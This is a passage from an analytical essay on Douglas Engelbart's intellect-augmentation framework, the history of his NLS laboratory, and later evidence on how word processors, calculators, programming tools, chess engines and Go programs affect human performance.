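Each step is plausible, but it is only something a writer *could* do. When real word processors arrived, the students Perkins described mostly used them to correct spelling and grammar. Engelbart thought that even if suitable machines went on sale the next day, researchers would have to experiment a good deal to develop methods that made good use of them.

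For eight years he had kept his ideas and reading notes on cards with notched edges, so that he could pull out all the cards on a topic with a needle. Once he tried to write a memo about a research project entirely from such cards. The cards fell into three groups: what the memo should achieve, how to organize it and what to put in it. Each group divided further. Copying and rearranging statements soon became tedious. He had no convenient way to record which considerations had led to which decisions, and after changing a statement he could not always remember why he had chosen the wording. Keeping track of the cards left him too little attention for the memo.

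This is the closest the report comes to a trial of a complete intellectual task. It describes concretely the obstacle that a computer might remove, and how the effort of using a tool can cancel out its benefit. He could only guess whether he would have written a better memo without the obstacle.

### A brick tied to a pencil

The linguist Benjamin Lee Whorf had argued that the language people use affects how they think. Engelbart proposed what he called the Neo-Whorfian hypothesis, that the means by which individuals handle symbols outside their heads directly affect how a culture's language and its capability for effective intellectual work evolve.

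He placed this in a history of four stages. In the first, people thought with concepts that had no words. In the second, they attached symbols to concepts, so that a herder could remember the number 27 instead of what each of 27 sheep looked like. In the third, they began to draw and write, with sticks in sand and later with pencils. In the fourth, automated stage, a computer would arrange, store and transform symbols before a person's eyes in response to small amounts of instruction. He warned that people could not foresee the concepts of the fourth stage, just as people who had never written anything down could not have foreseen long division.

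Douglas Engelbart wanted a simple test of how tools affect thinking, and found it easier to make a tool worse than to make one better. He imagined that people as intelligent as us had evolved in a world where the handiest writing instrument was as awkward as a brick. He then tied a pencil to a brick and found that he wrote more slowly and less precisely with it. He had to write larger when he hurried, and copying a passage twice tired his untrained hand and arm. He reasoned that people in such a world would have kept records differently, which would have affected commerce and government. Fewer people would have bothered to write out long calculations or careful arguments, and new ideas would have come more slowly.

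Engelbart's experiment measured handwriting. He explored the consequences for civilization in a thought experiment that followed, and claimed only that it gave his hypothesis a little intuitive support. Later studies of number words and of the Vai script suggest that symbolic tools affect what people can do, though in fairly specific ways. They do not settle his hypothesis, which concerns how a whole culture's language and abilities develop over time.

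The harm done by a worse tool also doesn't show how much a better one would help. If a writer spends one hour of a ten-hour essay typing, a tool that makes typing five times faster saves only 48 minutes, but one that makes it five times slower adds four hours. People who write with bricks would be much worse off than people with pencils, even if people with computers were only slightly better off.

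### Two very large claims

Two of the "realizations" that Engelbart drew from building the framework go much further than the rest. The first is that the intellectual effectiveness of a given person today "has little likelihood of being intelligence limited". The second is that there is "no particular reason not to expect" gains in personal intellectual effectiveness comparable to those in "personal geographic mobility since horseback and sailboat days". The second claim was conditional on a concerted effort to improve the whole system of person and tools.

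In support of the first, he said that dozens of disciplines could contribute improvements, and that progress would continue until all of them had stalled. This is a reason to expect room for improvement outside the brain, but intelligence may still be a limit as well. Elsewhere in the report he said that memory, intelligence and the perception of patterns affect work at many levels of the hierarchy, so their effects compound. If that is right, a more intelligent person with the same tools should do considerably better.

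The report supports at most a weaker version of the claim, which avoids the conflict. If effectiveness is roughly intelligence multiplied by the quality of a person's tools and methods, doubling either one doubles the result. Better tools are then worth pursuing at any level of intelligence, and so is more intelligence.

The comparison with travel is easier to quantify, since an airliner at 900 kilometres an hour is about 60 times as fast as a horse trotting at 15. For a tool to speed up existing mental work by that much, it would have to leave less than 1.7 per cent of the work untouched. By Licklider's log, a tool that sped up only preparation would leave 15 per cent untouched. Engelbart's definition also covers better solutions and problems that people could not solve before, so he was not claiming that work would become 60 times as fast. But he proposed no measure, and it is unclear what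 gain would be comparable to the one from horses to aircraft. By writing "no particular reason not to expect", he also put the burden of proof on doubters.

Engelbart's report gives only one figure for the overall benefit, and it comes from a fictional researcher named Joe, who demonstrates a future system to a visitor. Joe says that three people using such a system together are perhaps ten times as effective as three similar people without it. In the demonstration, he deletes and moves words with a light pen, enters text at 180 words a minute and links statements into arguments that the computer can search. Engelbart called this scenario fanciful but believed it was conservative.

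The premises of the framework vary a good deal in the support he gave them:

| Premise | Support in the 1962 report |
|---|---|
| People solve complex problems by means of learned tools, concepts and methods | Argued from everyday activities |
| An improvement in one process can lead to changes in many others | Argued from the imagined writing machine |
| The work need not wait for a theory of how the brain operates | Argued from the success of schools without one |
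| Better-designed concepts would improve people's understanding | Stated as a basic hypothesis of the study |
| The tools for handling symbols shape language and thought | Assumed "for the sake of discussion" |
| Intelligence is unlikely to be what limits people today | Asserted, without a measurement |
| Gains could compare with those in travel | Asserted, without an estimate |

Engelbart acknowledged much of this. He presented his main idea, that redesigning tools and methods can significantly raise effectiveness, as a hypothesis and called for testing it. In *A Conceptual Framework for the Augmentation of Man's Intellect*, a shorter version of the report, Engelbart (1963) described the framework as tentative and told readers not to take it as "a collection of factual statements". The introduction to that version contains neither of the two large claims.

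### Programmers first

Engelbart wanted to begin with the quickest gains, which he expected to come from combining a computer with a screen that would serve a person minute by minute and new working methods that took advantage of it. The equipment was very expensive at the time. A display cost between $20,000 and $60,000, and fast computer memory cost between 60 cents and $1.50 per character, so the memory to hold a single 3,000-character page cost at least $1,800. He expected prices to fall, and he pointed out that most requests would need only a few thousandths of a second of computing, so many people could share one machine without noticing.

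He chose computer programmers as the first users, partly to keep the research manageable. Programmers can solve realistic problems alone, without a large library of reference material. Their main working documents are programs, which follow strict rules, so a computer can process them more easily than a lawyer's brief. Programming is also easier to judge than most other complex work, because one can run the program and see if it works. Since diplomacy lacks these advantages, gains in programming are a poor basis for predicting gains there.

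His most important reason was that the researchers were programmers too. They would be building tools for work they did every day, so each success would help them with the next. He proposed that a group of four to six people work on improving their own programming, starting with simple ways of composing and changing text. They were to become good at whatever programming their research required. Early tools could be rough, since the team would learn from using them and might soon find its first ideas obsolete.

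Once this had worked, he would divide the effort between two groups. One would keep making tools for the researchers themselves, "lifting itself by the bootstraps", and the other would turn the results into systems for people elsewhere. These outside users would get a basic set of tools and a second set for making more, so that they could adapt the system to their own jobs. This strategy, called bootstrapping, uses each improvement in tools and methods to make the next. It addresses the delay that had slowed older tools, because inventors would be the first to use their own inventions and would not have to wait for a market or a school system.

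Engelbart thought the first group's research could probably "spiral upwards indefinitely". Whether it could depends on the feedback factor *k*. Engelbart argued that the feedback would exist but did not estimate its strength. In 2008 Eliezer Yudkowsky objected that such tools leave the brain, which is at the centre of the loop, largely unchanged.

Engelbart deliberately kept the plan for measuring progress informal. He had earlier recommended controlled experiments with trained subjects and careful records, but by 1962 he wanted only enough method to tell when an improvement had occurred and which of two innovations was worth more. He thought that if the team was making headway, its members would obviously be writing programs sooner or finding the faults in other people's programs faster. If no gains were obvious after a year, it would be time to bring in more science. A small team can notice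 that a three-day job now takes one, but it would have trouble telling how much of the difference came from the tools and how much from a year of practice, because the plan did not call for a second team that practised without the tools.

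## Engelbart's laboratory and its outcome, 1963 to 1992

Engelbart's plan got off to a slow start at the Stanford Research Institute (SRI). He recalled in *The Engelbart Hypothesis*, a set of conversations published by Landau and Clegg (2009), that colleagues laughed at the idea of writing on a computer because secretaries did the typing. SRI gave his team little access to the equipment bought with his grant. Licklider, by then at the Pentagon's Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA), arranged better access, and NASA funding kept the project going. By 1969 Engelbart had about 30 people and a working system.

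### Writing in NLS

Engelbart's group called its computer system the oN-Line System, or NLS. *A Research Center for Augmenting Human Intellect* (Engelbart and English, 1968) describes one computer serving twelve screens, ten of them normally in the researchers' offices.

NLS users wrote in numbered "statements" instead of pages. A statement could be a heading, a phrase or a paragraph. The statements formed an outline, so 3E4 was the fourth item under 3E. A writer could refer from any statement to any other by number or name. Rearranging the file changed the numbers but not the names.

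A user could get an overview by displaying only the top two levels of the outline, or only the first line of each statement. Users could also filter the statements, for example to show only those in which "memory" came within four words of "allocation". Skilled users changed the view several times within a few seconds, and they could freeze a few statements at the top of the screen while they moved through the rest. Engelbart had none of these functions when he tried to write a memo from notched cards.

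Editing commands combined an action with a unit of text. To delete a word, the user typed D and W, pointed at any letter in the word and pressed a key to confirm. Typing M and B, for "move branch", moved a statement together with everything beneath it. The right hand pointed with the mouse, a small wooden box on two wheels. The left hand could enter letters on a keyset of five keys, pressed singly or together like the keys of a piano. Five keys give 31 combinations, and the letters followed binary numbering, so the user typed C, the third letter, by pressing the keys for A and B together. Typing on the keyset was slower than on a keyboard, but it let people give commands without letting go of the mouse. Engelbart and English estimated that about five hours of practice made the keyset worthwhile.

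The group also equipped a meeting room where six screens showed the same view to as many as twenty people. One person controlled the text, and the others could use mice to point at it with an arrow.

### Using NLS to build NLS

The researchers were their own experimental subjects. By 1967 they had used their text system for two years to produce most of their internal memos and all their proposals and reports. In 1968 Engelbart and English wrote that the latest version of NLS was only just becoming operational, and that doing all their work on it was still a goal. The Doug Engelbart Institute, which promotes his work, states instead that the team used NLS for all aspects of its work by that year.

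They also kept their programs in NLS, as outlines. A programmer could look at the top level to see what a program did, then open up one part to see how. The clearest case of bootstrapping was the way they changed NLS's own commands. At first they had drawn charts of what the user would type and what the screen would show, and then programmed each command separately. Later they wrote the description as structured text, in a language of their own called Control Metalanguage. Changing a command could then take three steps:

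1. Find the command's description in an NLS file.
2. Edit it with the ordinary NLS commands.
3. Run a translator program, which turns the description into a working version of the new command.

The description also served as documentation. The group had built the translator with Tree Meta, another of its tools, which produced translators. Any improvement in text editing therefore made the editor's own program easier to edit.

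This is the loop Engelbart had proposed in 1962, though a command that needed a new basic operation still required ordinary programming and a rebuilt translator. Engelbart and English wrote that the group could make the simpler changes "very quickly", but they gave no times. To estimate the feedback factor, one would need to know how long a comparable change took in, say, 1965 and 1968.

### Testing the mouse

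The group ran a controlled test of one component of its system, the device for pointing at the screen. English, Engelbart and Berman (1967), in *Display-Selection Techniques for Text Manipulation*, compared the mouse with a light pen, a joystick, a knee-operated lever, and the Grafacon, a pivoting arm made for tracing curves.

In each trial, a pattern of x's appeared at a random place on the screen. The target, in the middle of the pattern, was either a single x or a "word" of five. The subject hit the space bar with the right hand, reached for the device, moved a marker onto the target and pressed a switch. With the light pen, the subject pointed directly at the target. Eight people who already knew the system practised for two minutes with each device and then aimed at 32 targets of each kind. Later they went through the devices again in reverse order. Three newcomers did ten sets of eight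 single-x targets with each device, without practice.

The computer recorded how long subjects took to reach the device, how long they took to select the target, and how many wrong selections they made. English and colleagues also calculated times with a penalty for errors. They estimated that cancelling a wrong selection would take about 30 per cent as long as an average trial, so they added 3 per cent to the time of someone who missed one target in ten.

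| Device | Experienced users | Newcomers |
|---|---|---|
| Mouse | Fastest and most accurate | Slower than the light pen and knee lever |
| Light pen | Slower and less accurate than the mouse | Faster than the mouse |
| Knee lever | Slower and less accurate than the mouse and light pen in a few informal checks | Fastest |
| Joystick | Slowest and least accurate | Slowest and least accurate |

The knee lever did well with newcomers mainly because they didn't have to reach for it. Engelbart later recalled that the mouse had outperformed all the other devices, but this was true only for experienced users, some of whom had often used the devices in the laboratory that invented the mouse. English and colleagues warned against applying the results to whole classes of device, because their joystick tended to move the marker when the user pressed its switch, and their light pen had a clumsy holder.

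The experiment measured how fast and accurately people could hit a target, not whether they wrote or reasoned better. Yet English and colleagues held that their design effort was valuable because it improved such higher-level work. If pointing takes only a few minutes of each hour, doing it faster saves little time directly, as with faster typing. Engelbart hoped for larger gains from new ways of working that fast pointing would make practical, but an experiment with patterns of x's could not detect those gains.

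English and colleagues also concluded that a device's appeal to inexperienced users was a poor guide to its value. This view was sensible for people who would use NLS all day for years, but it became a handicap when the group needed to attract people who had never used the system.

### The 1968 demonstration

On 9 December 1968 Engelbart presented NLS at a computer conference in San Francisco. He wore a headset and worked at a console while a large screen showed the audience his face and his text. He began by asking how much value an "intellectual worker" would get from a computer available all day and instantly responsive, according to Slashdot's *50 Years On, We're Living the Reality First Shown*. For 90 minutes he and his colleagues showed text editing, links between documents and people working together on a shared screen. English later said they had simulated the video conferencing,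 multiple windows and networking to give a glimpse of how an integrated system might use them.

Charles Irby, who saw the demonstration and then joined the laboratory, said it "sent chills down your spine". But the demonstration could not settle Engelbart's opening question, because it showed what practised operators could do with NLS and did not compare them with similar people using other tools. Two months later, Electronic Design (1969) reported that the team "definitely" believed such tools could improve the quality of people's thinking, and that to prove it they were using their own tools to develop the system. Their daily use of NLS is fair evidence that they found it worth having, but they might have found it so whether it made them 10 per cent more productive or ten times as productive.

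### Beyond the laboratory

Bootstrapping was supposed to spread from the toolmakers to other people. To try this, Engelbart volunteered to run the information centre for ARPANET, the network that ARPA was building between research computers (Bardini and Friedewald, 2002, *Chronicle of the Death of a Laboratory*). He hoped that programmers elsewhere would come to the centre for documents and start using NLS for their own work.

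Most of them wanted a library. The laboratory offered electronic mail and the Journal, a permanent store of messages and documents that readers could search and link. The group added more than 30,000 entries to the Journal in five years, but neither service caught on elsewhere. The Journal could deliver documents easily because all NLS users shared one computer, while people on other machines already had simpler mail programs that were good enough.

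Running a service also interfered with the research. In 1973 Richard Watson, a manager in the laboratory, wrote that the staff had often seen the network's needs "in NLS terms" and so had failed to meet them. He added that user demands and changes from the research kept disrupting the centre's plans. Bootstrapping depends on constantly changing the tools, but people who rely on a service want it to stay the same. Elizabeth Feinler, who ran the information centre, complained that the rest of the laboratory treated it as a "foster child".

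English and others, including the programmer Jeff Rulifson, had left in 1970 and 1971 for Xerox's new Palo Alto Research Center (PARC). In January 1972 Engelbart set up compulsory weekly discussion groups to improve how the laboratory worked. Staff used them to object to unclear goals, to his habit of surprising them with plans, and to the drift from research into service. Some then turned to est, a commercial self-awareness course, and Engelbart offered to pay half the fee. Bardini and Friedewald rely heavily on a fictionalized account by the computer scientist Jacques Vallée for the est episode. In a review of Bardini's book about the laboratory, Bernstein (2024) calls this kind of evidence "discomforting", though he notes that the group's own electronic records reinforce it.

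ARPA stopped funding Engelbart's laboratory in 1974. SRI sold the project in 1977 to Tymshare, a computer company, and the aerospace firm McDonnell Douglas acquired it in the 1980s. The system, by then called Augment, gradually lost public attention.

### Why the laboratory failed

English and Rulifson left before the discussion groups of 1972 and about three years before ARPA withdrew its money, so neither the groups nor the funding cut can have driven them away. The cut probably did end the project. The complaints in the Journal are good evidence that the remaining staff were unhappy with Engelbart's management, but weaker evidence that a better manager could have competed with Xerox.

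NLS was also hard to learn. Besides the five hours of practice on the keyset, users had to learn the commands and the structured files. That is reasonable for someone who will use the system every day, but a lot for someone who wants to look up a document. PARC's designers dropped the keyset, kept the mouse and an ordinary keyboard, and aimed for a system people could learn easily. Difficulty helps explain why NLS didn't spread, but not why the people who knew it best went elsewhere. They didn't abandon it entirely. According to *Designing Interactions*, PARC researchers built versions of NLS for their Alto computer, and these were impressively fast, with "a clattering of keystrokes".

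Personal computers help explain why Augment faded in the 1980s. Engelbart had designed it for groups sharing a large machine, and buyers were getting small machines of their own. Personal computers reached the market too late to explain why he lost his staff and his ARPA grant.

Engelbart may also have been wrong about how people think. He and English held that a person's concepts form a network, and that showing the connections on the screen would make the concepts easier to work with. They believed the group's own experience had established the value of structured text. Readers disliked the numbered statements at first but later preferred them, which could mean that the structure helped them think or only that they got used to it. The laboratory's collapse is weak evidence against the theory, since programmers would have moved to Xerox even if it had been correct. The narrow gains from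 mental abacus training and the Vai script are better reasons to doubt it.

The record best supports an organizational explanation for the laboratory's outcome. The laboratory lost several of its most experienced builders just as it took on outside users whose needs conflicted with its research. Better funding or a system that was easier to use might have helped, but the conflict came from the bootstrapping plan.

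### Improving the improving

Engelbart later described his strategy as three levels of activity, which Knowledge Federation's *The Incredible History of Doug Engelbart* illustrates with shoemaking. A work is making shoes, B work is improving the shoes and how they are made, and C work is helping the B group get better at making improvements. Engelbart observed that B work differs from one trade to another, while C work is much the same everywhere. A shoe company and a hospital could therefore share what they learned about making improvements, and he proposed "networked improvement communities" for this purpose.

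At Engelbart's laboratory, writing a report was A work, adding an editing command was B work, and creating Tree Meta, which made it easier to build the tools for adding commands, was C work. SRI's president later quoted Engelbart's summary of the idea, "The better we get, the better we get at getting better."

An invented example shows why the C level matters and why it is easy to neglect. Two firms each raise their output by 5 per cent in the first year. One continues to improve at 5 per cent a year. The other also invests in C work, which adds a percentage point to its rate every year, so it improves by 6 per cent in the second year and 7 per cent in the third. After three years the firms have reached 1.16 and 1.19 times their starting output. A manager could easily miss that difference, and a sponsor who judged the C work at that point might well cancel it. After ten years the firms have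 reached 1.63 and 2.47 times their starting output.

The example assumes that the rate of improvement keeps rising, which a real organization would have to show. If improvements become harder to find as the easy ones run out, C work may only keep the rate from falling.

Engelbart did not think that the spread of the mouse and linked documents had fulfilled his plan. Either Bardini or Friedewald visited him in the early 1990s for their research and found a "bitter man" working from two offices lent by a mouse manufacturer. They attributed his bitterness to the difficulty of getting his methods into wider use, not to a loss of faith in the vision. He told Landau and Clegg that society was spending millions on newer and faster tools but doing little research on the investments that would most augment human thinking. *Doug Engelbart's Unfinished Revolution* (Karabeg, 2016) reproduces his slides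 for a 2007 talk at Google, in which he wrote that digital technology could help make a better world, "but we've also got to change our way of thinking."

### Did the group get better at getting better?

Engelbart's plan had relied on the gains being obvious, and the praise that followed is mostly impressionistic. According to Communications of the ACM, the computer scientist Andries van Dam said at a fortieth-anniversary event for the 1968 demonstration that the tools' fast cycles of refinement "really raised the collective IQ of the group". The Doug Engelbart Institute's *Historic Firsts* describes the strategy as "very effective". Neither statement gives a figure. Neither Engelbart and English's 1968 paper nor Bardini and Friedewald's history reports a comparison of the group's output over time.

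Donald Wallace, a staff member, was less impressed. In November 1973 he wrote that programming had made some progress but still needed a breakthrough, which was "maybe long overdue". Engelbart had expected faster programming to be the first gain. But Wallace also argued in the memo that Engelbart was deliberately frustrating his staff to provoke a breakthrough, so it is hard to know how literally to take the memo.

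The laboratory produced many new features between 1963 and 1968, but it was also hiring people and moving through three earlier computers, so counting features would not settle the question. PARC's later success isn't a fair comparison either, because PARC had an extraordinary number of talented staff, including close to half of the world's top 100 computer scientists in the mid-1970s, according to IEEE Spectrum's *Xerox Parc's Engineers on How They Invented the Future*. If a second team had worked for years without NLS, a growing gap between the teams would have suggested that NLS was raising the rate of improvement, while a large but constant gap would have suggested a one-time gain.

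Without such a comparison, we can't tell whether the gain in use was large or small. The history is evidence against very strong feedback. A group whose improvements compounded rapidly should have pulled visibly ahead of everyone else, but by the early 1970s simpler mail programs were beating the group's own on the network. The history doesn't show that the feedback was too weak to sustain growth, because the departures interrupted the process after less than a decade. It also shows a practical weakness in bootstrapping with people. Part of each improvement was skill in using and extending the tools, and English and Rulifson took that skill with them when they moved to Xerox. The economist Robin Hanson returned to the case in his 2008 debate with Yudkowsky.

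## Computers in writing, programming, chess and Go, 1980s to 2025

Few people used Engelbart's system daily, but within two decades computers were ordinary school equipment. American schools had one computer for every 125 students in 1983 and one for every 4.2 in 2001, according to *The Effect of Computers on Student Writing* (Goldberg, Russell and Cook, 2003). By then researchers had done more than 200 studies of word processing alone.

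Most of this research measured what people could do while using a computer. In serious chess and Go tournaments, players may train with any program but must play without one, so a computer can improve their moves only through what they have learned from it.

### Word processors

The cleanest way to measure how much a computer improves writing while it is being used is to have the same people write with and without one. Owston, Murphy and Wideman, in *The Effects of Word Processing on Students' Writing Quality and Revision Strategies*, asked eighth-graders who already knew computers well to write two papers on similar topics, one on a computer and one by hand, and varied which came first. Trained raters scored the computer papers higher on all four parts of their scale. The researchers also recorded some of the students' screens and saw mostly small-scale changes to the text, much as Perkins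 had described.

*The Word Processor as an Instructional Tool* (Bangert-Drowns, 1993) combined 32 studies that gave two groups the same writing lessons but let only one group use word processors for assignments. The groups with word processors wrote longer, better pieces, and Bangert-Drowns found that weaker writers benefited most. Students' attitudes to writing didn't improve. Goldberg and colleagues describe the improvement in quality as modest but consistent, with about two-thirds of 28 results favouring the word processor.

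Goldberg and colleagues' meta-analysis covers 26 studies of schoolchildren from 1992 to 2002. Students using word processors wrote better than students using pencils by an average of 0.41 standard deviations, across 15 studies with 838 students. If scores are normally distributed, the average student with a word processor wrote better than about 66 per cent of the students with pencils. Students with word processors also wrote more, by an average of 0.50 standard deviations across 14 studies. Typed pages look better than handwritten ones, which could sway raters, but Goldberg and colleagues reduced this risk by leaving neatness and spelling out of their measure of quality.

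Individual results varied widely, from a loss of 0.61 standard deviations to a gain of 1.25. The benefit tended to be larger for older students. In one three-year study that Goldberg and colleagues describe but could not include in the average, 72 third-graders wrote longer and better pieces on paper than on computers, even after keyboard lessons. Slow typing may explain part of this, because a child who has to hunt for each letter has less attention left for the story.

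None of this shows whether the students became better writers. Goldberg and colleagues had hoped to compare how much each group improved, but too few studies reported scores from before the lessons, so they compared only the final pieces. To measure whether students kept any gain without the computer, both groups would have had to write by hand at the end.

Bangert-Drowns suggested how a lasting benefit might arise. Someone who can easily change any sentence may come to see text as fluid and think less about the mechanics of writing. One classroom study in Goldberg and colleagues' review fits this idea. Students on paper planned, drafted, revised and proofread in turn, while students on computers revised as they wrote and more readily dropped an idea halfway through. But they were still using the computers, and they might have gone back to their old habits with a pencil.

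### Calculators

Research on calculators came closer to separating the two gains, because in some studies students took the test without them. *The Impact of Electronic Calculators on Educational Performance* reviews 34 studies, from elementary school to college. Typically, some classes used calculators in mathematics lessons and others did not. Students in the calculator classes did better at computation, especially when they could also use calculators on the test, but there was little sign that they understood mathematical concepts better.

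Much of the benefit appeared only while students were using calculators, and the skill they kept without them was mainly computation. Later reviews found that operational and problem-solving skills improved when calculators were part of both the lessons and the tests, and that the size of the effect depended on the students' grade and the kind of test.

These results give little support to the fear that calculators would ruin arithmetic, or to the expectation that students freed from long division would turn to deeper mathematics. Calculators give students time for deeper mathematics but no reason to spend it that way, so someone still has to teach the subject.

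### No silver bullet

Engelbart had chosen programmers as his first users partly because they build their own tools. The computer scientist Fred Brooks made the best-known argument that programmers' gains would stay limited. In *No Silver Bullet* (1986), he wrote that no single development in technology or management was likely to bring even a tenfold improvement in productivity, reliability or simplicity within a decade.

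He divided the difficulties of software into essence and accident, using "accident" to mean what is incidental. The essential work is to devise the concepts of a program, meaning its data, its algorithms and how they fit together. The accidental work is to express those concepts in a form that a machine can run. In a payroll program, for example, deciding what happens when an employee changes jobs mid-month is essential work. Writing that rule in a particular programming language, fixing the punctuation and waiting for the program to compile are accidental.

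Brooks believed that the essential work was hard for reasons no tool could remove. Programmers merge parts of a program that are alike, so a program grows mostly by adding different parts. Much of the complexity is also arbitrary, because programs have to follow rules set by the tax office and other departments, whereas a physicist can hope that nature follows simple laws.

Brooks's argument uses the same arithmetic as the speed-up formula, with the essential work as the part that doesn't get faster. Speeding up the accidental tasks can make the whole job ten times faster only if they took more than nine-tenths of the time, and he doubted that they still did.

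Brooks wrote that most observers credited high-level languages, which spare programmers the details of the machine, with at least a fivefold gain in productivity. Suppose a high-level language cut the work on a program from 100 hours to 20, and half of those 20 hours were still accidental. A perfect tool could then save only 10 more hours, which would double productivity.

Brooks also gave the example of Unix, an operating system whose shared libraries and file formats let programmers connect programs that had been awkward to combine. Each new tool worked with all the existing ones, which encouraged people to build more. He credited Unix and a similar system, Interlisp, with multiplying productivity by whole numbers. But he expected further work on such environments to bring only marginal gains, because their designers had tackled the largest problems first.

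He contrasted this with computer hardware, whose performance for a given price had risen a millionfold in 30 years, doubling about every 18 months. Programmers had all that extra power but did not become nearly a million times as productive. A tool can therefore improve far more than its users do.

### How the prediction fared

Nine years later, Brooks (1995) reported in *"No Silver Bullet" Refined* that no independent user had come forward with a tenfold gain from a single technique. He wrote that the dispute came down to what fraction of the work is accidental, which could in principle be measured. It was his opinion, "and that is all", that the fraction was about half or less, which would limit the remaining gain to a factor of two. He added that nobody who had replied to him had put the fraction as high as nine-tenths.

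The figures he collected from consultants were rough:

- Capers Jones believed that productivity on equivalent programs ten years apart had tripled with structured methods, which is about 12 per cent a year.
- Ed Yourdon saw people getting fivefold improvements from workstations and software tools.
- Tom DeMarco had not seen any organization improve tenfold in ten years, even with every technique combined.

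Brooks forecast in 1986 that all the innovations under way could together produce a tenfold gain. In 1995 he conceded that even this looked too optimistic.

Some critics thought Brooks had drawn the wrong boundary. Brad Cox, who founded a company based on his disagreement with Brooks's article, wanted programmers to assemble software from interchangeable parts made by others. Brooks agreed enthusiastically, because someone who reuses a part avoids the conceptual work of designing it as well as the typing. He had made a similar point about buying software, that having *n* users in effect multiplies its developers' productivity by *n*. Brooks's ceiling doesn't apply to the buyers, because they don't have to develop the software at all.

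David Harel, another computer scientist, asked what would have happened if someone had published the same argument in 1952, before most of the great improvements. Brooks replied that nobody in 1952 could have claimed that accidental difficulties were a small part of the work. The programmer Dan Luu later made a similar objection more forcefully in *Against essential and accidental complexity* (2020), arguing that people fail to notice accidental difficulty when it is so great that they never attempt the task.

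Luu describes two jobs he had recently done. The first was to download a large set of log files and classify what he found in them. With modern languages, libraries and searchable answers to programming questions, writing the code to parse the files took minutes, and he estimates that in 1986 he would have been lucky to do it in an hour. The second was to query and plot a huge store of data on how his company's software used its computers. Collecting such data would have seemed absurd in 1986. Even in 2020, he thought, essential difficulty made up no more than 1 per cent of that second job.

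Luu also points to tools that Brooks had no reason to list. In the late 1990s, Microsoft had 1,400 developers working on Windows 2000, but they could merge only about 100 changes on a good day because their version control system handled branches badly. He thinks better tools for merging, testing and building software could have made such work ten times faster.

Luu's examples don't refute Brooks's prediction, because they combine dozens of inventions over 34 years, and a tenfold gain over that period is only 7 per cent a year. They are stronger evidence against the idea that all the remaining improvements together could at most double productivity. That limit applies only if the job stays the same, and programmers kept taking on larger jobs as individual steps became easier. The limit also depends on how much of the work is accidental. If half is, removing it all would double productivity,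 and if 99 per cent is, the gain would be a hundredfold. Both men estimated this share from experience, and neither timed a sample of programmers to check.

Neither of them asked how well programmers work once the tool is gone. Brooks came close with a prediction about Ada, a 1980s programming language that its supporters expected to transform the field. He thought Ada would contribute most by leading organizations that switched to it to train their programmers in modern design. That would be a retained gain, because the programmers could apply the training in any other language.

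### The productivity paradox

Economists met a similar puzzle in national statistics. In 1987 Robert Solow remarked that "You can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics." American output per hour had grown by nearly 3 per cent a year in the quarter-century before 1973, then by about half that until the mid-1990s, even as businesses were buying computers. Growth recovered to nearly 3 per cent for about a decade and then slowed again. Part of the explanation may be that statisticians struggle to measure improvements in service and variety. The gains may also have been delayed. The economic historian Paul David compared computers to electric motors, which raised factory productivity strongly only in the 1920s, some 40 years after the first power stations, once owners had rebuilt their factories around them. But national productivity also depends on oil prices, schooling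 and much else, so these figures are weak evidence of how computers affect the people using them.

### Human-computer chess

In 1997 IBM's computer Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov. A year later, in León, Spain, Kasparov played a match against the Bulgarian grandmaster Veselin Topalov in which both players used computers. They drew 3–3. Kasparov had beaten Topalov 4–0 in ordinary rapid chess a month earlier, and he thought the computers had cancelled his advantage in calculating tactics. Six games are too few to prove that, but the result is what one would expect if a tool gives both players a skill at which one of them excels.

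Later "freestyle" tournaments allowed any combination of humans and computers to enter. Two American amateurs, Steven Cramton and Zackary Stephen, won one in 2005 with three computers, ahead of grandmasters who also had computers. Kasparov concluded that players with a good process for working with computers could beat both a strong computer alone and a strong player using a computer with a worse process. Many people have since cited the win as proof that a human with a computer beats either one alone.

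The 2005 tournament is weak evidence for that. Chance can strongly affect a single tournament, and the result doesn't distinguish the effect of the amateurs' judgement from the benefit of running several machines and comparing their answers. A proper test would have the team play against the same computers, with the same time to think but nobody choosing between their answers. People probably did improve on the programs' play in 2005, because programs still misjudged some kinds of position and a careful user could learn which ones.

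That advantage shrank as the programs improved. A person can help by rejecting a bad move or picking the better of two suggestions, but both become harder when the program is nearly always right, and overruling it then does more harm than good on average. The closest modern equivalent of freestyle is correspondence chess, where players may consult engines and have days for each move. The great majority of games at the highest level now end in draws, so a skilled operator has little room to outscore someone who just plays the engine's first choice.

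As chess programs improved, people using them produced better moves but contributed less to them, eventually almost nothing. A weak player with a phone can now produce better moves than the world champion, but the phone computes the moves, so it replaces the player's thinking rather than amplifying it.

### What Go players learned

On 15 March 2016 AlphaGo, a program from Google's DeepMind, completed its victory over Lee Sedol, a former world champion at the board game Go. Strong Go programs became available to other players in 2017. In *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty*, Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023) studied more than 5.8 million moves made by professionals between 1950 and 2021 to see whether players had learned from them.

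Shin and colleagues judged each move with KataGo, another superhuman program. For each decision, KataGo simulated 10,000 continuations and compared the player's chance of winning after the actual move with the chance after the move it rated best. Moves with a smaller gap scored higher on an index of quality. The researchers looked only at the first 60 moves of each game, where players seemed to learn most from the programs, and allowed for differences between individual players.

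The index hardly rose for 66 years, then rose sharply after 2016. Players also began to leave known sequences of moves earlier in the game. Shin and colleagues call a move "novel" if it is the first to make a game differ from every earlier game in their records. The table's values are sums of coefficients from their statistical model, with ordinary moves before 2016 set to zero.

| Kind of move | Before superhuman programs | After | Change |
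|---|---|---|---|
| Not novel | 0 | +0.60 | +0.60 |
| Novel | −0.61 | +0.50 | +1.11 |

Before 2016, when a Go professional departed from known sequences, the new move was usually worse. Afterwards, new moves were almost as good as known ones. Lee Sedol said that AlphaGo had made him wonder whether the moves he knew were right.

Shin and colleagues tested whether players had simply memorized what the programs play. When they removed the roughly 40 per cent of moves that matched KataGo's choice, the remaining moves had still improved. They also found improvement in moves 21 to 50, by which point 99 per cent of games have reached a position that no one in the records had faced before. Players' replies had improved even when the opponent had just departed from the program's best line, which would make a memorized sequence useless.

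These tests make pure memorization unlikely, but they don't show what the players learned instead, which could be general principles or a large stock of patterns that apply in many positions. The study also had no comparison group of professionals without access to the programs. Still, any other explanation would have to account for a sharp improvement just when the programs arrived, after six decades of almost none. It is less clear that novelty caused the improvement in quality, since players may have improved first and so been able to experiment more.

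Players had no program at the board, so this is a rather pure retained gain. It also occurred in experts who had trained since childhood and might be expected to have the least left to learn. The children who learned the mental abacus got better at arithmetic through a technique people had known for centuries, whereas Go professionals improved by studying a program that played better than any human teacher.

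### Teaching AlphaZero's ideas to grandmasters

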